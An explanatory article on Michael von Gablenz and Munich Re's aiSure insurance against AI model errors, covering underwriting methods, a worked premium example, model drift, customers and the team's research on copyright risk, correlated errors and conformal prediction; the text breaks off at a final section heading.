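# Michael von Gablenz and Munich Re's AI insurance unit

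## Who is Michael von Gablenz, and what does aiSure insure?

Michael von Gablenz heads Insure AI, a team at the German company Munich Re that insures businesses against losses from the mistakes of AI models. The team has written these policies since 2018 and sells them under the name aiSure. In the Munich Re interview *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance*, he advises business leaders to be as rigorous about AI as they are about financial controls.

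His work interests people concerned with AI safety because an insurer that charges less for a reliable model gives developers a reason to make their models reliable, without the need for legislation. Munich Re's web page *Generating content with AI* summarises an interview in which von Gablenz told China Banking and Insurance News that premiums act as "soft regulation" and signal a model's quality. Trout, a researcher at an AI insurance start-up, likewise expects the way this market matures to affect AI safety profoundly.

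Munich Re is best known as a reinsurer, a company that takes a share of other insurers' premiums and in return bears part of their claims. It also insures businesses directly. Insuring against software errors resembles reinsurance, as Jascha Prosiegel, Munich Re's underwriting lead for AI risks in North America, explained in *Insuring AI*, a talk to actuaries. A reinsurer estimates how much a portfolio of policies will cost in claims and covers losses above that expectation. An insurer of AI can similarly estimate how many predictions in a portfolio will be wrong and cover errors above that number.

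### The supplier's guarantee

In the first form of aiSure, the policyholder is a company that sells an AI model, such as a start-up whose software detects fraudulent payments. A shop considering the software cannot easily tell how many frauds it will miss, and may insist on a long trial. To reassure the shop, the start-up can offer a performance guarantee, a promise to compensate the shop if the software performs below a stated level. But the guarantee puts a liability on the start-up's balance sheet, according to Munich Re's *aiSure* page. A small firm's guarantee is also worth only as much as the firm can pay. Munich Re takes over the liability in exchange for a premium.

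The guaranteed level varies by model. Dennis Bertram heads AI underwriting at Mosaic, an insurer that offers the cover with Munich Re. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Bertram gave the examples of a property valuation within 10% of the final sale price, a quality-control system that detects 95% of defects and a fraud detector that identifies at least 98% of fraudulent transactions.

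Munich Re examines a model in two steps before it backs a guarantee, according to the company's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The team first reviews how the supplier built and maintains the model, looking for weak points such as training data that do not represent the cases the model will handle, or poor procedures for monitoring and updates. It then uses past performance to estimate how likely the model is to fall short. Prosiegel's outline of the second step includes stress tests and a check on how results vary over time and between subsets of the data. The subsets matter because a detector with an excellent average may do badly on foreign cards, for example, and its average will then worsen if the shop's foreign sales grow.

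Underwriters need historical data comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes to judge whether the promised accuracy is realistic, The Royal Gazette reports. Even a good model is hard to insure in this way if it is new and has no such data.

Munich Re also points customers to two research papers on estimating how likely a particular answer from a model is to be wrong. Both use conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses data held back from training to put error bounds around a model's predictions. Normally the user picks a confidence level, say 95%, and the method returns a set of answers wide enough to contain the right one 95% of the time. *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (2024) reverses the procedure by starting from the model's answer, finding the confidence level at which the method would return approximately that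 answer, and using this level to estimate the chance of error. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (2023) deals with models that predict numbers, such as house prices. It criticizes an earlier method whose estimates do not, in theory, always err on the cautious side, and so could understate the risk to whoever has to pay for the errors.

Generative AI is harder to examine because a chatbot's reply seldom has a single correct version to compare it with. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* recommends that the evaluation cover one specified task, that the supplier restrict what users can ask, and that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a hallucination (false or invented output presented as true). The chatbot's error rate can then be measured like any other model's.

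If the examination goes well, the policy sets an error threshold, above which the insurer starts to pay, and a limit on how much it will pay. Mosaic offers limits of up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, according to Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*. The premium depends on how robust the model proved in the examination. If errors later pass the threshold, the supplier owes its customer compensation under their contract. The insurer pays the supplier, which passes the money on to the customer.

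Mixides describes this structure as "parametric-like". With a parametric trigger, insurance pays a preset amount when a specific event occurs, according to the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body. aiSure also has a measurable trigger, which allows quick settlement without a long investigation, but Munich Re describes its payout as "amounting to the losses incurred" rather than a preset amount.

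Some losses take more care to measure because they have more than one possible cause. A borrower may default because the lender's model misjudged them or because the economy worsened. In its summary of a Financial Times report on US mortgage lenders, Munich Re describes cover for "excess" defaults linked to the model's misclassifications that excludes broad economic downturns.

### Companies that use AI themselves

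The second form of aiSure covers companies for their own losses from AI they use in their operations, whether they built the model or bought it. Munich Re's standard example is a car manufacturer that uses AI for the final inspection of its vehicles. If the model's error rate rises above the agreed threshold and substandard cars leave the factory, Munich Re covers the manufacturer's financial loss.

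Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* describes a different case, a regional bank that wants to replace its property valuers with its own models. The bank's professional indemnity insurance had protected it against overvaluations, and the bank worries about what will happen when a model overvalues a property. Munich Re reviews the model and pays when it makes a mistake "that a human valuer would not have made". This standard is looser than a percentage because somebody has to judge how a competent valuer would have priced the house.

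Between them, the two forms cover three kinds of loss:

- **Contractual liabilities** are what a supplier owes its customers under a performance guarantee.
- **Own financial losses** are what a company loses when AI that it uses goes wrong, for instance through lost revenue or an interruption of its business.
- **Legal liabilities** are the costs of claims by third parties, over discrimination or copyright infringement for example, and both suppliers and users can insure against them.

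The threshold model works least well for legal liabilities. To insure a university against claims that its admissions software discriminates, the insurer and the university must first agree on a numerical measure of fairness. Researchers have proposed many such measures, some of them mutually exclusive, and courts don't have to follow any of them. Munich Re concedes that a lawsuit can succeed even if the AI model did well on the chosen measure.

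### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A supplier guarantees that its detector will miss no more than 1% of frauds. Its customer, an online shop, faces 10,000 attempted frauds a year and loses €500 on each one that gets through. The guarantee therefore allows 100 misses a year. The policy limit is €500,000.

In one poor year the detector misses 150 frauds. The first 100 are within the guarantee, so the shop bears that €50,000 loss. The other 50 cost it €25,000, which the supplier owes the shop and the insurer pays. The policy's €500,000 limit would matter only in a far worse year. If the detector missed 1,500 frauds, the 1,400 beyond the guarantee would cost the shop €700,000. The insurer would pay €500,000 of that, and the supplier would have to pay the remaining €200,000.

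To set a price, the insurer has to estimate how often such years will occur. Suppose the examination suggests that the detector will miss 0.8% of frauds in nine years out of ten, with a small chance of missing more. The third and fourth columns of the table show the result, and the last two show the same detector after its miss rate has risen by 0.4 percentage points in every kind of year.

| Kind of year | Chance | Misses at first | Payout at first | Misses after the rise | Payout after the rise |
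|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 80 | €0 | 120 | €10,000 |
| Poor | 8% | 150 | €25,000 | 190 | €45,000 |
| Very poor | 2% | 400 | €150,000 | 440 | €170,000 |
| **Average over many years** | | | **€5,000** | | **€16,000** |

The €5,000 is the expected loss: 8% of €25,000 plus 2% of €150,000. Actuaries call a premium that just covers the expected loss the net premium, and *Privacy-Enhancing Collaborative Information Sharing through Federated Learning* (2024) treats this as the least an insurer can charge. The actual price is higher. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of how firms adopt AI when they can insure it, adds loads for stress and expenses to the expected loss to get the basic premium. With invented loads of €4,000 for the stress of very poor years and €3,000 for expenses, the supplier in the example would pay €12,000.

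Bad luck accounts for very little of the expected loss. If the true miss rate stayed at 0.8% and each miss were independent of the others, the total would exceed 100 by chance in a little over 1% of years, and then only by a few misses. The insurer is paid mainly to cover the risk that the true rate is higher than estimated from the test data, or rises later.

The choice of threshold also greatly affects the expected loss. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions a guarantee that a detector will catch all fraudulent transactions. If no misses were allowed, the insurer in the example would pay for 92 misses in an average year, and its expected loss would be €46,000 instead of €5,000. Most of the premium would then cover routine, predictable errors.

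### What drift does to the price

The rise in the table's last two columns is an example of drift, a change in the data or the world after a model was tested that changes its error rate. Prosiegel distinguishes two kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when the shop starts selling in a new country and the detector receives buying patterns that were rare in its training data. In concept drift, the inputs may look the same but their meaning changes. For example, fraudsters might learn to imitate loyal customers, so that a purchase that used to be innocent is now quite likely to be fraud.

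In the example, the ordinary miss rate rises by half, from 0.8% to 1.2%, but the expected loss more than triples because every ordinary year, which used to fall below the threshold, now exceeds it and brings a claim. An insurer that had sold the policy for €12,000 could now expect to pay out €16,000 a year, before its own expenses.

Drift also weakens the evidence the insurer used to set its price, because past performance is a good guide only while new cases resemble the old ones. Standard conformal prediction has the same weakness, and the Insure AI team's current research includes versions of it for language models given unfamiliar data.

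A supplier may not control the change, because many products run on a large general model that another company maintains, and an update to that model can make the product worse overnight. For such products, Munich Re requires closer monitoring and says it can pause the cover when the underlying model gets significantly worse, move the threshold, or adjust the price. These clauses protect the insurer from the €16,000 year in the example. But the insurer could also suspend the guarantee just as the model starts to fail, so a buyer would want to know exactly when it may use them.

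### How it differs from cyber and liability insurance

Cyber insurance developed around attacks and breaches. The broker Superscript, which has sold aiSure alongside its own cyber policies, describes those policies as protection against ransomware, data breaches, hacking and malicious employees. A fraud detector can miss a fraud without any of these occurring, even when its software is running normally.

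Technology errors and omissions insurance, which companies often buy together with cyber cover, comes closer. It can pay for purely economic losses, but it typically requires the "failure" of a technology product or service. The Insure AI team argues in Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* that a systematically wrong model might count as a failure, but a single hallucination or a brief period of poor performance might not, even if it was expensive.

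Ordinary general liability insurance applies when someone brings a legal claim against the policyholder. It covers physical harm to other people or their property and often excludes purely financial losses. The shop in the example has suffered no physical harm, and the supplier may not have been negligent. aiSure's performance cover pays when the error rate exceeds the threshold, even without physical harm or a finding of fault. Munich Re considers it suited to frequent small losses that add up, while traditional casualty insurance protects against rare catastrophes.

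In practice, these types of insurance overlap. aiSure's legal liability cover applies to lawsuits, and the Geneva Association reports that many insurers are extending cyber and professional liability policies to generative AI, usually with lower limits or extra conditions. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 threats from AI and found that Munich Re's public materials often focus on model performance and drift. They coded what insurers publicly claim to cover and caution that the signed contract may differ. This also applies to Munich Re's descriptions of aiSure, because claims depend on the wording of the individual policy.

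## How did Munich Re's AI insurance begin and grow?

Munich Re says it issued its first AI policy in 2018, for an anti-fraud model, but does not name the customer. It was probably Fraugster, a German-Israeli start-up whose software checked online payments for fraud in milliseconds. In April 2018, *Munich Re backs InsurTech start-up on AI-driven online sales security* (Sheehan, 2018) reported that Munich Re had tested and insured the software. The insurer's data analysts had examined the statistical theory behind the algorithm, the quality of the checks and the IT infrastructure. Fraugster wanted to reimburse shops for any fraud it failed to catch, and Munich Re insured it against the cost.

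The potential cost was large for a start-up. Fraugster's clients handled about €100 billion of online sales a year. Card fraud cost online sellers 1.5% of their revenue on average, which would be €1.5 billion a year for these clients. Fraugster's software presumably stopped much of this fraud, and some clients may not have bought the guarantee. But even 2% of those losses would have been €30 million, about twice what Fraugster raised from investors that November.

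Munich Re had no AI insurance team at the time. According to Intelligent Insurer's *Munich Re validates start-up Fraugster's AI-based platform* (2018), its Special Enterprise Risk Team arranged the cover and a subsidiary, Great Lakes Insurance, provided it. Bertram, the Mosaic underwriter, told The Royal Gazette that Munich Re did not yet brand this type of insurance as AI. Munich Re's venture capital arm also joined Fraugster's $14 million funding round in November, so the group had a financial stake in a company whose software it vouched for.

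Fraugster's guarantee seems to have taken more than one form. FF News' *Anti-fraud start-up Fraugster raises $14m in new series B round* describes an insured product that took over "the full liability for each transaction". Munich Re's *Case Study* (2021) describes compensation when the chargeback rate is higher than expected. (A chargeback is a payment that the bank takes back from the shop after the cardholder disputes it.) The second form should be much cheaper to insure because the shop bears the ordinary level of fraud itself.

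### A dedicated team

aiSure found few takers at first. Banham (2022), in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*, dates its launch to the end of 2018, some months after the Fraugster policy. Munich Re insured its first large language model in 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT. Business picked up as more companies adopted machine learning, and in 2021 Munich Re formed a dedicated team, which Michael Berger came to lead, to sell aiSure more widely and develop other AI policies.

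Munich Re ran the new team jointly with HSB, an American insurer in the group. One early American customer was Spectrum Labs, a San Francisco company whose software detected toxic behaviour on online platforms. When Spectrum Labs announced its aiSure-backed guarantee, it did not state the promised accuracy or the compensation. It said more about Munich Re's "independent validation" of the software, which its chief executive, Justin Davis, expected to give customers peace of mind.

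Jascha Prosiegel moved from Munich to San Francisco in 2021 to build the team's US business, according to Munich Re's *Jascha Prosiegel*. A mathematician and certified actuary, he had joined Munich Re in 2014 and worked on specialty underwriting and product development. In 2025 he became Head of Insurtech Programs at Munich Re Specialty, another part of the group. He oversees partnerships there with agencies that underwrite on insurers' behalf and specialise in automation and AI.

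Peter Bärnreuther came to AI from cryptocurrency insurance. He has a doctorate in physics and said in the podcast episode *Insuring Non-Determinism* (Deighan and Diesinger, 2025) that he chose risk management when he left academia because it has a lot to do with numbers. After a year at the consultancy Accenture, he joined Munich Re, where he developed cover for crypto risks. He later became chief underwriting officer of the crypto insurer Chainproof, then returned to Munich Re as an underwriter on the AI team. There he structures cover for poor model performance, faulty output from generative AI and infringement of intellectual property.

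Alexandra Matthews has a law degree from the University of Western Australia and held a fellowship in intellectual property law at Harvard. According to AI Data Analytics Network's *Alexandra Matthews*, she led the development of Munich Re's insurance against discrimination claims. She also hosts the podcast *AI – Safe and Sound*, about AI in business.

By early 2024, half the team worked in the United States and half in Munich. Berger told Risk & Insurance in *6 Questions for Munich Re's Michael Berger* (2024) that demand was strongest in the US, Europe and Israel, where many start-ups build models for fraud detection and cybersecurity. The team had also seen some demand from India and Japan but was not focusing on them.

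### What the team has insured

According to Bärnreuther, companies that sell AI bring in more business than companies that use it. Most of the sellers are start-ups with a good product but no reputation. IT security has been by far the most successful field, followed by renewable energy and batteries.

The German company TWAICE estimates the health of electric vehicle batteries, which a manufacturer would otherwise have to remove from the vehicle to test. It builds a "digital twin", a computer simulation of the battery, and keeps updating it with data from the real one. electrive's *Twaice issues new guarantee on battery analysis findings* (2022) reports that the company began to guarantee its results in December 2022. If an estimate is wrong by more than 2%, the customer receives eight times what it paid.

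Sources disagree about whether the payout is based on the price of the battery or the fee for the analytics. Carrier Management quotes Berger as saying that customers would get eight times what they paid "(for the battery)", but the magazine added the bracketed words. TWAICE promises eight times the amount paid for the analytics, and Bärnreuther also describes a multiple of the payment to TWAICE. The difference matters because an electric car's battery costs thousands of euros. If the analytics fee were €50 per battery, for example, the customer would receive €400, whether the bad estimate had cost it nothing or €5,000. Basing the payout on the fee limits what TWAICE can owe to eight times its revenue from the guaranteed analyses, but it may leave a customer with a large loss mostly uncompensated.

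The Viennese company raicoon (2023) makes software that monitors solar power plants, and guarantees that the software will detect 100% of faults with zero false alarms. A detector could easily meet the first guarantee by always raising the alarm, or the second by never raising it, but to meet both it must make no errors. However, raicoon's announcement refers to "all measurable faults", which presumably excludes faults that leave no trace in the plant's data.

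Bärnreuther said Munich Re could take on such an ambitious guarantee because raicoon had plenty of data on past performance. He also said the software had raised users' energy output by 6% and cut their operating costs by 25%. He said the guarantee had increased raicoon's sales, but gave no sales figures.

Barkr, which values luxury goods that borrowers offer as collateral, has terms closer to ordinary insurance. If a valuation is wrong, Barkr pays the difference, and Munich Re covers Barkr's liability. Unlike TWAICE's fixed multiple, this compensation grows with the size of the error.

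### The extension to generative AI

The team had described its method for examining models in a white paper, *De-Risking AI Ventures*. After ChatGPT's release, it published another, *Insuring Generative AI*, on applying the method to models that produce text and images. In it, Munich Re treats hallucinations as one more kind of insurable error.

The white paper is more cautious about copyright and privacy because it was unclear how courts would rule. One proposal is to insure models whose training method mathematically limits how likely they are to reproduce protected material. For other models, the insurer could run a large sample of prompts and count how often the output is too close to a copyrighted work. It could also simulate attacks that try to extract private data and measure how many succeed. Munich Re hoped to move from this performance-based cover to full liability insurance as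 the law became clearer. It did not insure environmental harm from AI.

Berger said in February 2024 that the team was designing copyright and discrimination policies with existing clients. Munich Re now offers suppliers and users of generative AI an intellectual property policy that also covers their legal costs. The risk remains difficult to price. An insurer can test a fraud detector against thousands of attempted frauds a day, but Bärnreuther said in October 2025 that data on what infringes copyright were sometimes hard to obtain. He still hoped copyright cover and legal AI would become growth areas.

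### Known losses

Munich Re has disclosed a few claims, without naming the customers or the amounts. Berger told Risk & Insurance about a fraud detector that happened to receive more difficult cases than its training data had contained. Its performance dropped and the customer made a claim, although the customer's data scientists had done nothing wrong. In another case, the customer's monitoring did not catch concept drift quickly enough. Restoring the model's performance took a couple of months, during which the model continued to make automated decisions and the extra errors cost the customer money.

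Berger said none of the losses had really come from a mistake by a data science team. This is generous in the second case, since better monitoring might have shortened the months of poor performance.

Bärnreuther's example dates from the pandemic. A company insured by Munich Re used a model to detect card fraud, and the model had learned that short-term hotel bookings were a good indicator of fraud. When the lockdowns came, many honest customers began to make such bookings. The model flagged more legitimate payments and missed more fraud, and the company could not retrain it fast enough to avoid "several small losses". This may be the same case as Berger's second example, since both involve a change in the data and slow retraining.

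The example also explains some of the team's precautions. Almost all its policies last one year, so it can reconsider the price or decline to renew. Before insuring a model, the team asks how quickly its developers could retrain and release it if the world suddenly changed.

Such precautions help less if many models fail together. A new attack could defeat several fraud detectors at once, and an update to a large general model could worsen every product that depends on it. Insurers call this accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces losses on many policies. According to Bärnreuther, an insurer can do little about it except set limits. Munich Re caps its total cover for fraud models and tries to spread its copyright policies across products that use different underlying models.

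### Selling through other firms

Munich Re began to use outside sellers in May 2023, when the broker Superscript started offering aiSure to its technology clients. A broker finds customers, but the insurer decides whether to accept them. In early 2024 Berger said that the team worked mainly through Munich Re's own insurance companies, but was open to reinsuring AI policies that other insurers sold.

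Mosaic has a larger role in its partnership with Munich Re, announced in February 2026. According to Mixides, Mosaic underwrites and markets the cover itself and uses aiSure to evaluate the risks. Munich Re has also brought aiSure to South Africa with a local partner, iTOO. In October 2026 it scheduled an online seminar for other insurers on AI risks and how to underwrite and price them. Munich Re reserved the seminar for its "most valued clients".

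These arrangements could help the business grow beyond what one specialist team can handle. The team's data scientists talk directly to each client's model developers, and Bärnreuther said in October 2025 that the team still looked at every case carefully and was not yet in "production mode". A partner that does its own underwriting can take over some of this work, but it then needs the expertise to judge a model.

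### Mortgage lenders and the newest customers

The best public evidence of the sums involved comes from US home loans. On 22 December 2025 the Financial Times published *US mortgage lenders insure against artificial intelligence screening errors*, about MKIII, a start-up that screens borrowers for credit unions and community banks. Lucas's *AI makes mistakes?* summarises the report. MKIII had 11 employees and had referred about 5,000 new customers that year. Its model did almost all the screening, while one person spent three hours a day reviewing borderline cases.

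MKIII's service includes insurance against its model's errors. Munich Re agreed to cover the risk directly, and the reinsurer Greenlight Re also provided capacity. Armilla, an AI insurance start-up, evaluated the software. MKIII's co-founder Bryan Adler said the main benefit for lenders was "capital relief", because the insurance reduces the capital they must hold against the loans. The lenders together paid millions of dollars in premiums for tens of millions of dollars of cover. MKIII said the cover would allow them to make hundreds of millions of dollars of home loans.

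By November 2026, Munich Re had added LiveEO and Sustaind to the customers on its aiSure page. LiveEO analyses satellite images for signs of deforestation to help companies comply with European Union rules on products linked to it. aiSure covers certain losses from LiveEO's misclassifications. Sustaind's software monitors legal changes in more than 120 countries. Both companies help their customers follow regulations, but Bärnreuther said that regulation was not usually why companies bought AI insurance. Most buyers were start-ups that wanted to win their customers' trust.

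### Can outsiders measure the growth?

Munich Re does not publish the premium volume, number of policies or team size for its AI insurance, so outsiders cannot measure how fast the business has grown. The mortgage figures do not show Munich Re's share, because several insurers provided the cover. Computer Weekly's *Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance* contains no sales figures, and Berger was describing an area where Munich Re expected to grow.

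The aiSure page gives a rough indication of growth. It showed seven cases in May 2025 and twelve entries in November 2026, but two of the twelve, Mosaic and iTOO, are sales partners rather than insured models. Qumata, one of the earlier seven, had been removed. Munich Re chose which examples to advertise, so the increase may reflect its marketing more than its sales. The announcements also do not give the number of customers who renewed their policies after the first year.

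## What is known of his career, and how did he come to lead the unit?

Very little about von Gablenz's career is public, and no known source explains how he came to lead Insure AI. Munich Re says he has worked on AI risk and insurance since 2018, the year of its first AI policy, but does not say what he did before that or which posts he has held since. Another company page lists him as "Dr." but does not give his field or university. NBC News named him as head of the unit in late 2025, and almost everything else public about him dates from then or later.

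Munich Re's interview with him gives his title as Head of Insure AI and lists him in Palo Alto, California. In June 2026 the company's team page still gave that title but placed him in Hartford, Connecticut, the home city of its subsidiary HSB. Neither page mentions a move, and his location in December 2026 is uncertain. His one known research paper gives a Munich address for all three authors, but this is probably just the company's head office, since an earlier paper places one of them in California.

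### Michael Berger

Until about October 2025, public sources named Michael Berger as the head of Insure AI. Risk & Insurance described him in March 2024 as "Palo Alto-based", and Computer Weekly also called him the head of Insure AI. According to Urosevic's *Insurers brace for 'silent AI' exposures as underwriting methods evolve*, Berger was Munich Re's head of AI insurance when he spoke at the National Insurance Conference of Canada. In a Data Science Conversations podcast episode released on 28 October 2025, Bärnreuther talked about joining "the team from Michael Berger". He was describing an earlier career move, so his remark does not show who led the team that month.

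Berger's career is better documented. Mplify's *Michael Berger*, a conference speaker's biography, says he has worked from Palo Alto since 2016 and previously designed corporate insurance and reinsurance for Munich Re in Munich and London. He has a doctorate in finance and an MBA from the Bundeswehr University Munich, a master's in philosophy from Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, and a master's in information and data science from the University of California, Berkeley. No source attributes these degrees or posts to von Gablenz.

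The public record does not show whether von Gablenz succeeded Berger or whether the two names belong to one person, so it is impossible to tell how much of the unit's early work was von Gablenz's.

### The research he describes

Munich Re's interviewer asked von Gablenz what he had learned from research with "partners like Oxford and Stanford". He described three areas: reducing copyright infringement by image generators, measuring how the errors of different models coincide, and estimating how likely a model is to be wrong. He said the team uses the findings in pricing, underwriting and controlling accumulation risk.

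Most of the papers that match his descriptions list other people as authors. Munich Re researchers Neeraj Sarna and Yuanyuan Li wrote much of this work. According to Urosevic, Berger said the company had hired people with doctorates in mathematics and statistics directly from universities to develop new ways to quantify AI risks.

### Keeping copyrighted characters out of pictures

An image generator can reproduce pictures from its training data, which exposes its developer and users to copyright claims. The team has tested whether rewording a request, without altering the model, makes such reproduction less likely.

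The first study, *Safer Prompts* (Reißinger, Li and colleagues, 2025), was a collaboration between LMU Munich and Munich Re. The researchers took 5,000 captions from data used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 and had the model generate an image from each. For 67 captions, the image was very similar to a training image, scoring above 0.85 on an automatic measure of similarity. For each of these captions, they then generated 75 new images with each of four kinds of prompt.

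With the plain caption, 41% of the images exceeded the threshold, far more than for ordinary captions, because the researchers had selected the riskiest ones. A detailed instruction to be original reduced the figure to 20%, and a "chain-of-thought" prompt, which sets out steps such as adding novel elements and checking the result, reduced it to 10%. A program that predicts aesthetic ratings scored the chain-of-thought images as noticeably less attractive. Telling the model in the same prompt what to leave out made no statistically significant difference.

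In December 2025, Sarna, Li and von Gablenz published a follow-up, *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, in which they tested 50 copyrighted characters, including Mario, Batman and Pikachu. Characters are a hard case because a picture can infringe even if the training data contain nothing like it, such as a picture of Mario dancing when the training data only show him standing.

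The study used the image generators Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and PixArt. Human judges who knew the characters decided whether each picture infringed copyright. The researchers preferred people to software because automatic detectors either raise false alarms or miss obvious copies. The judges were assessing resemblance, but a court might also consider other questions.

The simplest prompt named the character. The researchers changed it in three ways, separately and in combination:

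- **Rewriting** replaces the name with ten descriptive keywords. For Mario, these might include a red hat, a mustache and blue overalls.
- **Extra wording** asks for something original. The "task instruction" version requests inventive shapes, different colours and fantastical clothing. The chain-of-thought version asks the model to imagine a new interpretation, add a creative twist and check that the result is legally distinct.
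- **Negative prompting** gives the model the character's name separately, as something to avoid.

Negative prompting works differently here than in the May study, where the prohibition was a sentence in the prompt. These generators start with random noise and gradually remove it. With negative prompting, the model makes two predictions of what to remove at each step, one for the wanted prompt and one for the unwanted name. It multiplies the first by 7.5 and subtracts 6.5 times the second, which pushes the picture away from the character.

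The table gives the number of characters, out of 50, for which the judges found an infringement.

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | PixArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 34 | 39 | 33 |
| Name + chain of thought | 19 | 40 | 31 |
| Name + task instruction | 3 | 36 | 30 |
| Keywords only | 6 | 19 | 16 |
| Keywords + chain of thought | 2 | 14 | 13 |
| Keywords + task instruction | 2 | 18 | 14 |
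| Name, with negative prompt | 6 | 8 | 22 |
| Name + chain of thought, with negative prompt | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| Name + task instruction, with negative prompt | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Keywords, with negative prompt | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Keywords + chain of thought, with negative prompt | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Keywords + task instruction, with negative prompt | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Extra wording alone worked well only on Stable Diffusion 2, where the task instruction cut infringements from 34 to 3. On each of the other two models, it prevented only three. Sarna and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more, so a prompt containing the character's name is harder to make safe. The wording may also have suited the older Stable Diffusion 2 better because they had GPT-5 write variants of a draft prompt and picked the one that best balanced low infringement and relevance on that model.

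Rewriting and negative prompting accounted for most of the reduction in infringements on the newer models. Together they cut infringements on Stable Diffusion 3 from 39 to 5, and adding extra wording cut them to 1 or 2. A difference of a few characters could be chance, since each method produced only one scored image per character.

The small sample matters to an insurer, which needs to know how often the remaining failures will occur. Even if the characters were a random sample, zero infringements out of 50 would be compatible with a true rate of about 6%. At that rate, 10,000 requests for such characters would produce about 600 infringing pictures.

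### What the safer prompts cost

Even a blank image would avoid infringement, so the researchers also measured relevance with software that scores how well an image matches the character's keywords. Extra wording usually lowered the score by 5% or less. The largest drop, about 10%, came from the task instruction on Stable Diffusion 2, where it had also prevented the most infringements.

Negative prompting lowered relevance more, by about 15% on Stable Diffusion 2 when it was added to the character's name. For some characters, Stable Diffusion 3 produced only an empty background, which counted as a success on the infringement measure. Rewritten prompts scored well on relevance, but they had an advantage because the same keywords were used to prompt the model and to judge the picture.

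Some successful pictures were still useful. Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*, became a generic snowman, and Buzz Lightyear became an astronaut with wings. Other characters were harder to disguise. PixArt's pictures of Groot infringed with the plain prompt, with negative prompting and with the task instruction added. Stable Diffusion 3's Pikachu was still recognisable despite new clothes and some new colours.

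The best methods also require the system to know which character to avoid. In the experiment, the researchers supplied the name and the keywords, but a commercial product would have to recognise the character from whatever the customer typed. It would also need a model that accepts a separate negative prompt. An insurer could more easily ask every client to add a standard instruction, but that instruction alone did little on the newer models.

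### Models that fail together

The second area von Gablenz described is accumulation risk. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) measures how often different models make the same mistakes. Yang Lin works for HSB, and von Gablenz is not an author of the paper.

Suppose two fraud detectors each miss 5% of frauds. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same fraud 0.25% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, this will happen about 3.6% of the time, or 14 times as often. The average number of misses is the same in both cases, but the correlated detectors are more likely to both miss many frauds in the same year, so an insurer of both would need more capital to survive such a year.

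Li and colleagues examined three situations in which errors might coincide. In the first, different companies train different kinds of model on the same public data. In a test on Californian house prices, every pair of models had positively correlated errors. The correlation was strong, above 0.7, between some similar methods, such as two that combine many decision trees. Correlations varied more for models that classify pictures. They were more widespread for language models trained to judge the tone of financial news, which the researchers attribute to the models' similar architecture.

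In the second situation, companies use the same method and data but slightly different inputs. The researchers built eight house-price models, each lacking one input. The models' errors were all moderately to strongly correlated, most strongly among models that had lost an unimportant input, such as the age of the housing. Changing a minor input does little to diversify a portfolio if location and income still drive every prediction.

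The third situation, in which many products adapt one general model, is the most relevant to current AI insurance. Li and colleagues adapted several general models to several tasks and found that models that did well on one task tended to do well on others. The pattern was weaker when the tasks differed more, as with sorting news by topic and detecting emotions.

This last result is only indirect evidence about accumulation. It shows that the choice of general model affects performance across tasks, but not that two products built on the same model will fail at the same time. Researchers could test that by updating a general model and measuring how many products built on it get worse. The experiments also used small data samples and models the researchers had not tuned for accuracy, so the correlations may differ for commercial products. The researchers say their conclusions apply only to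 the data and models they tested.

### Estimating a model's chance of error

The third area relies on conformal prediction. The Oxford partnership produced a paper on this in 2023, *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, by Sukrita Singh and Agni Orfanoudaki of the University of Oxford, with Sarna, Li, Lin and Berger.

An insurer of house valuations could use the paper's method to estimate how often the model will be wrong by more than 10%. In the simplest case, the insurer tests the model on houses that were not in its training data. If 30 out of 1,000 valuations are off by more than 10%, the estimated chance of such an error is about 3%.

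The method is more useful when the mix of houses changes. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 test houses were rural, and the model misvalued 20 of them but only 10 of the 900 urban ones. If rural houses then grow from 10% to 40% of the business, the method gives each rural test house four times its original weight and each urban one two-thirds. The estimated chance of error rises from 3% to 8.7%, although the model has not changed.

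The researchers tested this on simulated data, for which they could calculate the true error rate. When the data changed only slightly, all versions of the method gave cautious estimates on average. As the change grew, only the weighted versions remained cautious on average, while the unweighted ones understated the risk. The weighted estimates also became more variable, so an insurer might want a larger safety margin in its price.

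Von Gablenz describes conformal prediction as independent of both the model and the distribution of the data, so it doesn't require errors to follow a bell curve, for instance. But the weights correct only for covariate shift, such as the growth in rural business, and not for concept drift, such as a property crash that changes what the same house is worth. The simulation also used the exact weights, which an insurer would have to estimate.

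The mathematical guarantee applies to the average over all cases, not to each one. That suits an insurer, whose costs depend on the total number of errors. It is less reassuring to a patient whose medicine dose depends on a single prediction, because the model can do badly for one group even when its average is good. Munich Re's more recent research partly addresses this by combining conformal prediction with tests of whether a decision treats people fairly. AISTATS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted that work for 2026.

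The Stanford partnership is harder to trace. According to Urosevic, Berger told the Canadian conference that the team had worked with Oxford, Stanford and Berkeley and had published the results. The papers on copyright, correlated errors and predictions like those of house prices list no authors from Stanford or Berkeley, although the team has published other research.

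## What does he say insurance can do for AI safety, and does it hold up?

Von Gablenz has argued publicly for AI insurance in a few remarks to journalists and an interview on Munich Re's website. He heads the team that sells this insurance. He talks about errors that a business can measure and price, such as invented facts in a chatbot's replies. He has made no known statements about AI alignment or catastrophic risks.

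### Errors that engineering cannot remove

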